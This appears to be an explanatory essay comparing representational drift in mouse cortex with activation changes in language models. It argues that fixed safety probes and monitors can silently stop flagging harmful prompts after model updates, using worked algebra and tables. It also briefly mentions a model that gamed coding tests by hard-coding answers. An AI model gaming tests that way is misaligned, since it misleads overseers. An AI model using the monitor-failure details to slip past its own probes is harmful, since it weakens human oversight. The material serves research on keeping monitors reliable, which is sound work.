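# Co-adapting internal readouts and fixed external probes when representations change

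## The argument and the terms it uses

Brains and artificial neural networks carry information in patterns of activity, and those patterns can change while behaviour stays the same. The usual example is a mouse in a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. A visual cue shows which way to turn, and for weeks the mouse turns correctly on more than nine trials in ten. Over the same weeks, a largely different set of neurons comes to mark its progress through the maze. Driscoll and colleagues published this experiment in 2017, and Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019) reviewed it in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*. A key made on the first day to show which neurons fired in which stretch of the maze would be mostly wrong by the last day, and the mouse's behaviour would not reveal the error.

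Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, fit small classifiers, called probes, to a model's internal activity. They hope to catch harmful requests or deceptive intentions that the text alone might not reveal. But they then go on changing the model, and a probe may lose its original accuracy even if the model keeps all its abilities or gains new ones.

### Codes and the things that read them

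A *representation*, or code, is the pattern of activity in neurons or a network layer that carries a given piece of information. In a language model, the activity at one layer is a list of numbers, h = (h₁, …, h_d). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the list at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt. If prompts that contain somebody's home address push h in one direction and other prompts do not, that direction represents personal information.

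*Representational drift* is change in a representation over time while the behaviour that depends on it stays the same. Rule and colleagues require only that behaviour show no obvious change. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) is stricter and requires that inputs, outputs and task performance stay the same while the code changes between two points in time and does not return to its earlier form. This definition excludes learning and forgetting because performance changes in both.

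That restriction needs some care with language models, because most of the changes at issue come from *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports fine-tuning an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on sets of 256 or 512 examples to change how it refuses requests. People fine-tune a model to change something it does, so fine-tuning as a whole is never pure drift, but one particular code can still drift during it. If a company fine-tunes a model on legal contracts, for example, the model might still recognise and refuse requests for weapons as it did before, but with the recognition now showing up along another direction in h.

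A *readout* is anything that turns a representation into a further signal. The motor areas that receive the mouse's maze code contain readouts, as does every later layer of a network. A classifier that an engineer attaches from outside is also a readout. *Co-adaptation* occurs when a readout and the code it reads both change in ways that keep them matched. For example, if one layer starts sending a number twice as large and the next layer halves the weight it puts on that number, the output stays the same.

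### Probes, monitors and two ways to be accurate

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that someone fits from outside to read one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. With h = (3, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5, the score is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The engineer finds w and b by training on examples with labels, say a thousand prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. A *monitor* is a probe in use, together with a threshold T: it raises an alarm if the score reaches T. With T = 1.5, the prompt above would set it off.

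Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little extra computation. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model, with almost no extra computation. A probe also has access to the model's internal state, while a text filter uses only the prompt and the output. Duan points out that this access ties a probe to the geometry of the activations in one particular version of a model, whereas a text filter carries over easily from one model to another.

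A *fixed probe* is one whose weights stay the same after it is first fitted (many papers call it "frozen"). It becomes *stale* when it loses accuracy because the model has changed.

Accuracy here can mean either AUROC or performance at the operating point, and a probe can do well on one and poorly on the other. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful prompts score 3 and 2 and two harmless ones score 1 and 0, the AUROC is 1 because each harmful prompt outscores each harmless one. The *operating point* is a monitor's false-positive rate (the share of harmless examples that trigger it) and true-positive rate (the share of harmful examples that it catches) at its set threshold. For these four prompts,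 a threshold of T = 1.5 gives a false-positive rate of 0% and a true-positive rate of 100%.

If an update to the model then lowers all four scores by 2, they become 1, 0, −1 and −2. Their order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 1. But no score reaches the threshold of 1.5, so the monitor flags nothing, and a developer who checked only the AUROC would miss the failure.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment in which something very similar happened. The average scores of harmful and harmless completions both fell during training, until the harmful average had crossed the fixed boundary, but the two classes remained separable throughout. The model was training against the probe and had an incentive to lower its scores, so the result shows that the two measures can diverge, but not how often a routine update would cause this.

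### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A representation can change while the function that depends on it stays the same.
2. Function stays the same because the readouts downstream change in step with the code.
3. An external probe does not change.
4. So a change that costs the system nothing can cost the probe its accuracy, and the system's behaviour gives no warning.
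5. Gains in capability bring changes of this kind.

Conclusion: a probe fitted before a gain in capability is least reliable when people most need it.

On this account, the inner readouts differ from the outer one because training corrects their mismatches. A network's later layers learn from the same errors as its earlier ones. If an earlier layer changes its code and a later layer no longer decodes it correctly, the output gets worse and training brings the two back into agreement. A probe's decoding errors don't affect the output, so nothing in the model's training corrects them.

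The failure therefore comes without warning. The updated model scores as well as before, or better, on its usual tasks, while the monitor returns the same low numbers it would if the model were safe. Duan calls this kind of failure "invisible without remeasurement". To find it, someone has to run labelled examples through the updated model and check the old probe against them.

The conclusion depends on premise 5 more than the premise's short wording suggests. If every update changed a model's codes by about the same amount, whether or not it made the model more capable, probes would become unreliable at a regular rate that had little to do with capability. The "least reliable" part of the conclusion therefore requires capability gains to disturb the codes at least as much as other updates do, and preferably more. The "most need it" part has a different basis. A model that has just become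 more capable can do things that nobody has tested yet, and a developer wants internal readings for exactly that untested behaviour.

The proposed remedy is to let the monitor adapt too. An engineer can *refit* the probe by training it again on labelled examples of the changed model's activations. Another option is to *realign*, which means mapping the changed model's activations back to the old coordinates, without labels, so that the old probe works on them. For example, an engineer might run the same few hundred unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and fit a map from the new h to the old one. A third option is to *co-train*, which means updating the monitor repeatedly during the model's own training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the probes that the researchers kept updating turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting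 direction. At 90 degrees, the new w has no component along the old one.

### Where the parts come from

No single author seems to have stated all five premises together with the conclusion. The argument combines work from two literatures that have developed mostly separately, though a few papers partly connect them.

The claims that neural codes change while behaviour stays stable, and that downstream circuits change with them, come from neuroscience, chiefly from work since the maze experiment of 2017. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) lists reports of drift in the hippocampus and in parietal, visual, auditory and piriform (smell) cortex, and treats it as a puzzle how a downstream circuit gets a stable output from a drifting code. Rule and colleagues explain this partly by co-adaptation, in which the areas that receive shifting sensory codes must adjust their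 connections or their own codes to remain consistent. They also describe drift along directions of activity that are irrelevant to the task, which can leave downstream circuits unchanged.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) come closest to combining premises 1 to 4 in one paper, *Not all solutions are created equal*. They study two-layer linear networks, which can be solved exactly, and show that the second layer can offset a change in the first, leaving the output unchanged. A linear decoder trained on the initial representation quickly lost accuracy as the network moved among equivalent solutions. Braun and colleagues connect this with drift in the brain and advise people who compare neural recordings and networks, but their paper is not about monitoring AI systems.

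The premise that probes stay fixed describes a habit of engineers and comes from work on activation monitors, most of it from 2026. Developers often train a monitor once and keep it while they update the model, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Duan describes an "implicit contract" in which the developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tunes it for a customer, and assumes that the representation the probe reads has not changed. Duan tested that assumption and found that probes frequently went stale after fine-tuning but rarely after compression.

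In *The Probe Went Silent*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) argues that a probe can fail with no adversary involved. Commenting on another team's experiments, the blogger distinguishes a model that learns to evade a probe from one whose representations shift away from it during ordinary training. The example is a model that learned to pass coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program, and also came to treat this as acceptable. The model's behaviour changed along with its representations, so the case is not drift in the strict sense, but the probe still failed.

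*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* provides limited evidence that learning and drift are linked. It describes models trained on a sequence of tasks with replay, which mixes old material into new training. The models could still do the earlier tasks, but their internal representation of the first task moved further with each later task. Holding that representation in place reduced drift but made the models worse at learning new tasks. These experiments concern how a memory survives new learning, and training on a sequence of set tasks differs from a language model becoming more capable in general.

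*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) comes closest to both the conclusion and the remedy. Probes matched to a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, and the paper concludes that monitoring such a model requires an explicit recalibration procedure. The finding concerns continued training, whether or not the model gained an ability in those steps.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, posted on the AI alignment forums, makes a related argument. It says that safety measures have so far had a "last-mover advantage" because developers apply them after the model has done most of its learning, and the model then stays the same. They would lose this advantage if the model kept learning in use. The post credits Samuel Knoche with an earlier version of the concern, that continual learning breaks the assumption of frozen weights. It applies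 the concern to tests made before release, which would become less informative about the model people actually use, and to the filtering of dangerous material out of training data, since the model could learn the same material later. A probe fitted before release also relies on the model staying the same afterwards.

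## How a network's output can stay fixed while a probe's reading changes

A little linear algebra is enough to show how the first four premises can hold together. Take a network with two layers and nothing between them. The first layer turns an input x into a code, h = W₁x, and the second turns the code into an output, y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Now pick any invertible matrix A, which means any linear change that a second matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹. The new code is

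h′ = AW₁x = Ah

and the new output is

y′ = W₂A⁻¹Ah = W₂h = y.

The network's output is unchanged for every input because the second layer received the correction A⁻¹. The fixed probe received no such correction, so it now computes w·Ah + b instead of w·h + b.

In the earlier example, the prompt had h = (3, 1), and the probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5 scored it 2.5, above the threshold of 1.5. Let the second layer be W₂ = (2, 1), so that y = 6 + 1 = 7. Let A swap the two numbers in the code, so that h′ = (1, 3). The corrected second layer is (1, 2), and y is still 1 + 6 = 7. The probe's score is now 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, which is below the threshold, so the alarm does not go off.

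*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such function-preserving changes, uses this two-layer case, with constants (biases) added to each layer, as its first example of a network symmetry. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, A has about 16.8 million entries, which can take any values that keep A invertible. Braun and colleagues' networks moved among equivalent solutions of this kind.

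### When the old probe still works

The new score can also be written as

w·Ah + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. So the old probe on the changed model gives exactly the scores that a different probe, with weights Aᵀw, would have given on the original model. Whether a fixed probe survives depends on whether Aᵀw would have been a good probe to begin with.

The probe's ranking stays the same if w·Ah puts the examples in the data in the same order as w·h did. Reordering examples within a class does not by itself lower the AUROC. If Aᵀw = w, every score is unchanged and the threshold still fits. If Aᵀw is w multiplied by a positive number other than 1, the order stays the same but the scores are rescaled, so the threshold is in the wrong place.

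The ranking of examples can hold on the data even when w and Aᵀw point in quite different directions. Suppose Aᵀw = w + u, where u is a direction along which the examples hardly differ. The extra term u·h then adds nearly the same amount to every score, so the ranking holds.

Anyone who knows A can also repair the probe exactly, without labels, by replacing w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Changing W₂ to W₂A⁻¹ transforms each row of W₂ in the same way.

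### Which changes real networks allow

Real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, and the next layer can't undo most choices of A once that function has been applied. ReLU, a common one, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the first layer produces (1, 1) for one input and (1, 2) for another. ReLU leaves both unchanged. But if we rotate these outputs by 90° before ReLU, they become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and ReLU turns both into (0, 1), so no later layer can recover the difference between the inputs.

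*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the permitted matrices for several functions. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible A is permitted. With ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons, rescale them by positive factors, or do both. Rescaling is permitted because doubling a number before ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterwards. With the sigmoid (an S-shaped function), A can only reorder the neurons.

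They also tested the ReLU result on a five-layer image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They applied a random A to one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after a permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation. Only the layers after the change could learn, so any accuracy the network regained came from readouts adapting to the new code. A permutation is enough to ruin a fixed probe, because the probe keeps applying its old weights to neurons that now carry different information.

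Probes on transformer language models often read the *residual stream*, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Each block reads this sum and adds its own output to it. Rotations are possible here because of how the blocks read the stream. In many current models, a block first applies RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, and then multiplies the result by an input matrix. A rotation does not change a vector's length. So if we multiply everything that goes into the stream by a rotation matrix Q, and multiply each input matrix by Qᵀ, which undoes Q, the nonlinearity inside each block receives the same numbers as before.

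In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this for every orthogonal Q, that is, every rotation with or without a reflection. The same Q must apply from the first embedding to the final layer, because the stream is a single sum. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and an engineer must first fold these factors into the next matrix. LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, needs more preparation because it subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). An engineer can rewrite such a model in RMSNorm form without changing its output, and then rotate it.

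Engineers rotate the stream to reduce the memory and computation that models need. *SliceGPT* rotates it so that its main directions of variation line up with single coordinates, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates it by a partly random matrix, which spreads a few unusually large values over all the coordinates and makes the numbers easier to store in 4 bits each. Before rounding, the rotated model gives the same output as the original. *La RoSA* (2025), a method that saves computation by skipping small activations, merges the same kind of rotation into the weights.

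A probe fitted on the original model and then attached to the randomly rotated one would read along a more or less arbitrary direction. Shire and Kim (2026) calculate in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any given one averages only about 0.012 in absolute value, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89°. The engineer who chose Q can preserve the probe's readings exactly by rotating w by the same Q. But Duan's finding that compression rarely makes probes stale does not apply to a probe that the engineer forgets to rotate.

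Transformers also allow other changes that leave the output fixed. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) note that one can multiply the whole residual stream by any positive number, since RMSNorm removes it, or reorder the attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Inside a head, the "value" vectors pass through an output matrix with no nonlinearity in between, so any invertible A can transform them if the output matrix absorbs its inverse. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's output determines only the product of the value and output matrices. The reading of a probe on the value vectors can therefore change while the output stays fixed, just as in the two-layer derivation.

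### A rotation

How much a rotation costs depends on its angle. Suppose that harmful prompts have codes centred on (1, 0) and harmless ones on (−1, 0), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each direction. The probe reads the first coordinate. After a rotation by an angle θ, the centres lie at +cos θ and −cos θ along the probe, while the noise along it is still 0.5. A random harmful prompt then outscores a random harmless one with probability

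AUROC = Φ(2 cos θ / (0.5√2))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Rotation | Gap between the class means along the probe | AUROC | False-positive rate at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.998 | 2.3% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.993 | 4.2% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 120° | −1.00 | 0.08 | 84% |

Small rotations barely affect the ranking, because the cosine falls very slowly near 0°. This makes it less surprising that Tsatsos (2026) measured rotations of 17° to 35° with hardly any change in AUROC in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The operating point is more sensitive to rotation. At 30°, the AUROC has fallen by only 0.005, but the false-positive rate has nearly doubled.

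At 90° the two classes are still as far apart, but along an axis to which w gives no weight. A refitted probe would score 0.998 again. At 120° the old probe ranks most of the harmful prompts below most of the harmless ones, which is worse than having no probe.

The table's results depend a good deal on the assumption that noise is equal in both directions. If the noise along the second axis were 2 instead of 0.5, a 30° rotation would bring some of that noise onto the probe's axis, and the AUROC would drop to 0.87. With no noise along the second axis, the AUROC would stay at 0.998 for any rotation of less than 90°, because the rotation would shrink the gap and the noise by the same factor.

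In real activations, some directions carry little and others carry a lot. SliceGPT removed up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters by deleting the directions in which the residual stream varied least, and the model kept 99% of its performance, so many directions must carry little. The few very large values that QuaRot has to spread out are the opposite case. The angle alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much a probe will lose.

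### A shift

Because layers also add biases, the codes can change in a way that no matrix A can produce. Suppose every code h shifts by the same vector c, so that h′ = h + c. Subtracting W₂c from the next layer's bias keeps the network's output the same, but the fixed probe's score changes by w·c on every example.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a standard normal distribution. A threshold of T = 2.326 gives 1% false alarms. If all scores rise by 0.5, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold to 1.826, and the false alarm rate becomes 3.4%. If they rise by 1.3, it becomes 15%. The AUROC does not change in either case, as in the earlier four-prompt example. Shire and Kim measured a similar increase in the false alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, after one real update that lowered the AUROC by only 0.0058.

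A downward shift is harder to notice than an upward one, which leads to complaints about false alarms. If harmful prompts in this example score 3 on average with the same spread, the monitor catches 75% of them at first. After all scores fall by 1.3, it catches 27%, and false alarms almost disappear. Someone who watched only the number of alarms might think the monitor had improved.

Stretching the scores has a similar effect. If an update multiplied every score by 1.5, the ranking would stay the same, but the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 6%. Li and Shen's rescaling of the residual stream would cause this kind of change.

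### Changes that only one side registers

So far, the downstream layers have had to adapt to keep the output the same. But some changes in the code leave the next layer's output unchanged without any adaptation, and some leave the probe's score unchanged. A readout *registers* a change if, with its old weights, it would give a different result. Each of the two readouts may or may not register a change, so there are four cases. To show all four, we add a third number to the code that neither readout uses, so that h = (3, 1, 0), W₂ = (2, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), with b = 0.5 as before. The output starts at 7 and the score at 2.5.

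| Change to h | Output with old weights | Probe's score | What registers the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (−2, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | Both |
| Add (1, 1, 0) | 10 | 2.5 | The next layer only |
| Add (−1, 2, 0) | 7 | −0.5 | The probe only |
| Add (0, 0, 1) | 7 | 2.5 | Neither |

The co-adaptation argument assumes a change that affects both the next layer and the probe. If it affects only the next layer, the network has to adapt but the probe needs no adjustment. As Tsatsos explains in his account of the method, a linear probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weight vector w, so movement perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. A large change in the representation can therefore require a lot of readjustment inside the network without harming a particular probe.

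A change that only the probe registers is a bigger problem for the argument, because it means a probe can go stale without any co-adaptation. Adding (−1, 2, 0) lowers the probe's score from 2.5 to −0.5 and turns off the alarm, yet no downstream weight had to change. So a developer who finds a stale probe cannot infer that the network's own readouts have adapted. The argument also doesn't need its second premise in such cases, since function stays the same simply because nothing downstream uses the direction that moved. The task-irrelevant drift that Rule and colleagues describe is the equivalent in brains.

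In a transformer with LayerNorm, each block subtracts the average of the coordinates before processing the residual stream, so adding the same number k to every coordinate has no effect on the network's output. A probe fitted to the raw stream does not subtract the average, so its score changes by k times the sum of its weights. The score stays the same only if the weights sum to zero, as they do for w = (1, −1). An engineer can prevent this particular change by subtracting the average before applying the probe.

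Many later blocks read the residual stream, so there may be few directions that none of them use, but there can be many that they use only weakly. A probe can rely on these weakly used directions because fitting puts weight on whatever separates the labelled examples, whether or not the network uses it.

### Whether training makes such changes

The derivation shows that a network can change its code without changing its output, but not that training ever causes this. The same mathematics gives some reason to doubt that it does. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss (the measure of error) fastest. Replacing W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along such changes.

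The network y = w₂w₁x has two layers with one weight each. The pairs w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 compute the same function. But gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, and this quantity is 3 for the first pair and −3 for the second, so this idealised training would never get from one pair to the other. Zhao and colleagues describe the general version for deep linear networks, in which a matrix called the imbalance between neighbouring layers stays fixed.

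Actual training takes finite steps, which break the rule. The survey cites work in which the imbalance shrank exponentially at large learning rates, and theory suggesting that gradient noise and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favour particular, more balanced solutions. So real training can move a network among equivalent solutions, but at least part of this movement is toward particular solutions and might stop once the network reaches one. Balance doesn't determine a unique solution, however, because rotating the code between two perfectly balanced linear layers gives another perfectly balanced pair, and a probe could be reading the code in either pair.

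There is better evidence that separate training runs produce different codes. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a network that performs badly, even when both originals do the same job well. Li and Shen searched for function-preserving changes to align two such models. For language models with 160 million parameters, they could then move from one set of weights to the other with almost no rise in loss, which suggests that much of the original mismatch came from different coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another using only a permutation and rescaling, and lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. An unrestricted linear map did better, so these symmetries did not account for all of the difference.

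This is a good reason to refit a probe before using it on another independently trained model. It is weaker evidence about updates, because independent runs start from different random weights, whereas an update starts from the weights the model had when the engineer fitted the probe.

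## How the brain keeps reading a code that drifts

The algebra shows that a code can change while the output stays the same. Neuroscientists have recorded such a change in the mouse brain over weeks. It is harder to establish whether the circuits that read the code changed with it, because none of the studies below recorded those circuits at the same time.

### A month in the same maze

Most of the evidence comes from the maze experiment with five mice that Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) describe in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what a mouse sees into how it moves. The first walls of the maze were white or black to signal which way to turn, and the stretch after them looked the same on every trial. The researchers imaged the cells nearly every day for about a month,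 using a fluorescent signal that brightens when a cell is active, and matched individual cells across days.

On any given day, different cells were active in different stretches of the maze, and together they covered all of it. Over the following weeks, most cells either lost their preferred stretch or came to prefer another, while other cells replaced them at a steady rate. A later analysis of the same recordings, *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020), found that 60% of the cells with a strong preference for one location changed it within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. Only about 7% of cells kept a consistent relation to the mouse's behaviour over intervals of 10 to 20 days.

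Driscoll and colleagues checked whether changes in how the mice ran could explain these figures, and whether the mice still needed this part of the brain once they knew the task. They modelled each cell's activity from the mouse's running, position, trial type and rewards, and found that the relation between activity and behaviour had itself changed. The mice also performed almost perfectly on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the task overnight and relearning it. In a separate group of mice, silencing the area cut performance from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after they had learned the task. The silencing may have spread to neighbouring areas, but the result suggests that the mice were using the code that drifted. These findings are good support for the first premise, at least in this part of the brain.

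Two of the mice later learned to respond to two new cues each. In this small sample, learning made the code change slightly faster within a session, but it drifted from day to day at about the same rate as before. The cells that responded to a new cue were disproportionately ones that had recently responded to the old cues.

### What a fixed readout loses

Rule and colleagues used the recordings from four of the mice to work out what a downstream neuron would face. Their decoder has the same form as a linear probe, with one weight for each recorded cell. When they fitted and tested it on the same day, its average error in estimating the mouse's position was 47 cm in a maze 4.5 m long, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. Similar decoders recovered the mouse's speed and the direction it faced.

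They found that a decoder's error grew with the number of days between training and testing. The paper shows this increase as a curve without giving a single rate, but they expect the code to change completely over months and conclude that drift will "eventually destroy any fixed-weight readout". This is partly because the most informative cells change over time. About ten well-chosen cells were enough to decode the mouse's behaviour well on a given day, but at most 1% of cells ranked in the top tenth throughout. Even cells that kept their preferred location became more or less reliable from one day to the next.

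Rule and colleagues measured how much of the drift ran in directions that a readout of position uses. They compared the change in average activity between sessions with two sets of directions: those in which activity changes as the mouse moves through the maze, which the readout depends on, and those in which activity varies from trial to trial at the same place, which is noise for the readout. Their alignment index is 0 for a random direction and 1 for a perfect match with the strongest direction in the set. Drift scored 0.36 for noise and 0.15 for position, while random drift would rarely have scored above 0.07 for position. The drift was therefore more aligned with noise, but enough of it ran along the position code to degrade a fixed readout over time.

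A decoder fitted on one day may not be the best fixed decoder. When many cells carry overlapping information, many weightings work about equally well on any one day, but some last longer than others. To find a lasting one, Rule and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all of a mouse's sessions together (7 to 10 sessions over 7 to 15 days). This multi-day decoder was only slightly less accurate than decoders fitted afresh for each day, though the difference was statistically significant. It also performed much better than a similar decoder did on simulated data in which the code drifted at the same speed but in random directions.

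Fixed weights therefore worked for a week or two, but the researchers found them using data from all of those days. On the first day, many other weights looked just as good, so neither the researchers nor a neuron in the mouse could easily have identified the ones that would last. The multi-day decoders also became less accurate as they covered more days, though more slowly than they would have if the drift had been random.

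### How much the weights would have to change

Rule and colleagues next let the weights differ between sessions, but penalised large changes. Weight changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to match the decoders fitted afresh each day. This calculation shows how much change would suffice if the right changes were made, regardless of how a brain might find them.

To see whether a simple mechanism could do so, they tried the least-mean-squares rule, which corrects each weight a little after every error:

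new weight = old weight + η × error × activity of that cell

where η is a small learning rate. Suppose two cells have activities of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the true value is 0.7, the error is 0.2, and with η = 0.1 the weights become 0.42 and 0.21. The same activity would now give an estimate of 0.525. A synapse, the connection from one neuron to another, could in principle carry out this rule because it needs only its own weight, the activity that reaches it and the latest error.

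In one mouse, with 144 cells tracked over 12 days, this rule came within 3% of the multi-day decoder's error while changing the weights by about 10% a day. The decoder that stopped learning after the first sessions got steadily worse. When the researchers replaced the real drift with random drift, the rule had to change the weights by 93% a day to do equally well, and with changes of 10% a day it did worse than guessing. Small weight changes are therefore enough only if the drift is far from random.

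In the brain, the weights might have to change even less. A typical neuron in the cortex receives input from at least ten times as many cells as the researchers could track, and with more cells each weight has to change less. When they pooled 1,238 cells from different mice into one artificial population, the necessary change fell below 4% a day. Synapses in the cortex turn over within hours to days, so changes of this size are not implausible.

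The main difficulty is the error signal, because the learning rule was given the mouse's true position at every moment, which a neuron deep in the brain can't access. Rule and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that brains might use two kinds of mismatch as error signals, one between an internal representation and the outside world, and the other between what one circuit predicts and what another sends.

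### Following a code without an error signal

A readout might keep up with drift even without an error signal. *Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) shows in simulations how known neural mechanisms could achieve this.

Suppose a readout neuron is active when the mouse reaches place X. Ten cells are active at X, and each connects to the readout neuron with a weight of 0.1, so the readout neuron's output at X is 1. One of the ten cells then drifts and becomes active at place Y instead. At the same time, another cell becomes active at X, but its connection to the readout neuron has a weight of 0.

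1. *Redundancy* limits the damage. Nine of the original cells are still active at X, so the output there is 0.9, while the cell that moved produces an output of only 0.1 at Y. The readout neuron is weaker but still prefers X.

2. *Homeostasis*, the tendency of a neuron to keep its own activity near a set level, restores the strength. The readout neuron becomes slightly more sensitive, and its output at X returns to 1.

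3. *Hebbian learning* strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The newcomer at X is active whenever the readout neuron is, so its weight grows. The cell that moved to Y is now mostly active when the readout neuron is not, so its weight fades. After a while, ten cells again drive the readout neuron at X, though not the original ten.

In step 3 the readout neuron's own output serves as the teaching signal, which works only because most of the inputs are still correct. In the model, the weights change only while the neuron's activity is away from its set level, so homeostasis also controls when this learning takes place. Rule and O'Leary replaced the tuning of 100 input cells one at a time until each had changed twice on average. The readout neuron kept its preferred place throughout with this learning, but with homeostasis alone it became increasingly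 sensitive to whatever input remained and eventually settled on a new place at random.

Over longer periods even the combined mechanism fails, because Hebbian learning pulls the readout neurons' preferences towards the few places where the input varies most. Competition between the neurons counteracts this by spreading out their preferences, but two neurons can still swap preferences, which would cause errors in any circuit that reads them.

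4. *Recurrent feedback*, from connections among the readout neurons, can prevent this. These connections store which combinations of activity belong together. If most of the neurons show the pattern for X and one of them has begun to wander, the feedback pushes it back into line. In simulations long enough for the input code to change completely ten times, feedback of this kind made the readout more stable than the other mechanisms could without it.

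The scheme works only if drift is slow. If all ten cells moved overnight, the readout neuron would have no output at X to learn from. The same would happen if the animal did not visit the maze for a long time, because the connections update only when the circuit is active. The feedback can also reinforce errors in the weights unless homeostasis is strong enough to prevent it.

A mechanism that relies on internal consistency can also fail on a circular track, where the preferred places of all the neurons can slowly rotate together. The neurons remain consistent with one another, so the mechanism has nothing to correct, although the whole map now points to the wrong places. A T-shaped maze does not allow this because its ends are distinct. The mechanism also requires that the stored combinations do not drift. Rule and O'Leary assume that some circuits are stable enough to hold these combinations,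 and they do not model how those circuits first learn the combinations.

### Why sudden changes are easier to follow

When a readout without access to the outside world receives an unusual pattern of activity, it has to distinguish a change in the code from an unusual event in the world. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) report that how easily it can do this depends on how individual cells drift. They compared two kinds of simulated drift. In one, every cell shifted its preference slightly each day. In the other, most cells kept their preferences while a few switched to completely new ones. They matched the two so that both scrambled the code in the same number of days.

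Their decoder had access to the true stimuli only on the first day. After that it used the correlations between cells, since two cells with similar preferences tend to be active together. A drop in the correlation between two such cells from 0.6 to 0.55 might be noise, but a drop to 0 probably means that one of them has changed its preference. That cell's correlations with cells whose preferences have stayed the same will show its new preference.

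For the same population size and speed of drift, sudden changes were always easier to follow. Adding cells helped in both cases because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cells. The adaptive decoder also stayed accurate in both cases long after a fixed one had fallen to chance, although its errors accumulated and could eventually make it fail.

Micou and O'Leary then looked for jumps in real recordings. In the parietal data from the maze, their fit attributed 73.6% of the change in the cells' preferences to sudden jumps, with a standard error of about 8 points. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, where drift is slower, the figure was 57.8%, with a similar error. This fits their prediction that faster drift would involve more jumps, but the difference between the two areas could be due to chance (p = 0.127), the animals were doing different things,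 and they call this part of the work preliminary. Their decoder is also an idealised best case, and no one has found such a mechanism in a brain. The recordings therefore show the kind of drift that an adaptive readout could exploit, but not that the brain has such a readout.

### How a fixed readout might survive

Three other explanations for stable behaviour rely less on downstream circuits learning new weights, and two of them need no such learning at all.

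#### Drift in unused directions

The simplest explanation is that the code moves only in directions that the readout ignores, like the changes in the previous section that left the next layer's output the same. Neuroscientists call these directions the null space of the readout. Rule and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work by Rokni and colleagues in 2007 and to several later papers.

The brain should be able to keep reading a drifting code to some extent without any special mechanism, because most changes in the population barely affect the signal it reads. Several hundred cells can change in several hundred independent directions, and most of these are nearly perpendicular to the one that separates left-turn trials from right-turn trials. Consistent with this, Driscoll and colleagues found that many cells gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only about 5% switched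 from one to the other. A cell that falls silent weakens the signal without reversing it, so a decoder trained on one day could still tell the two types of trial apart at above chance more than a week later.

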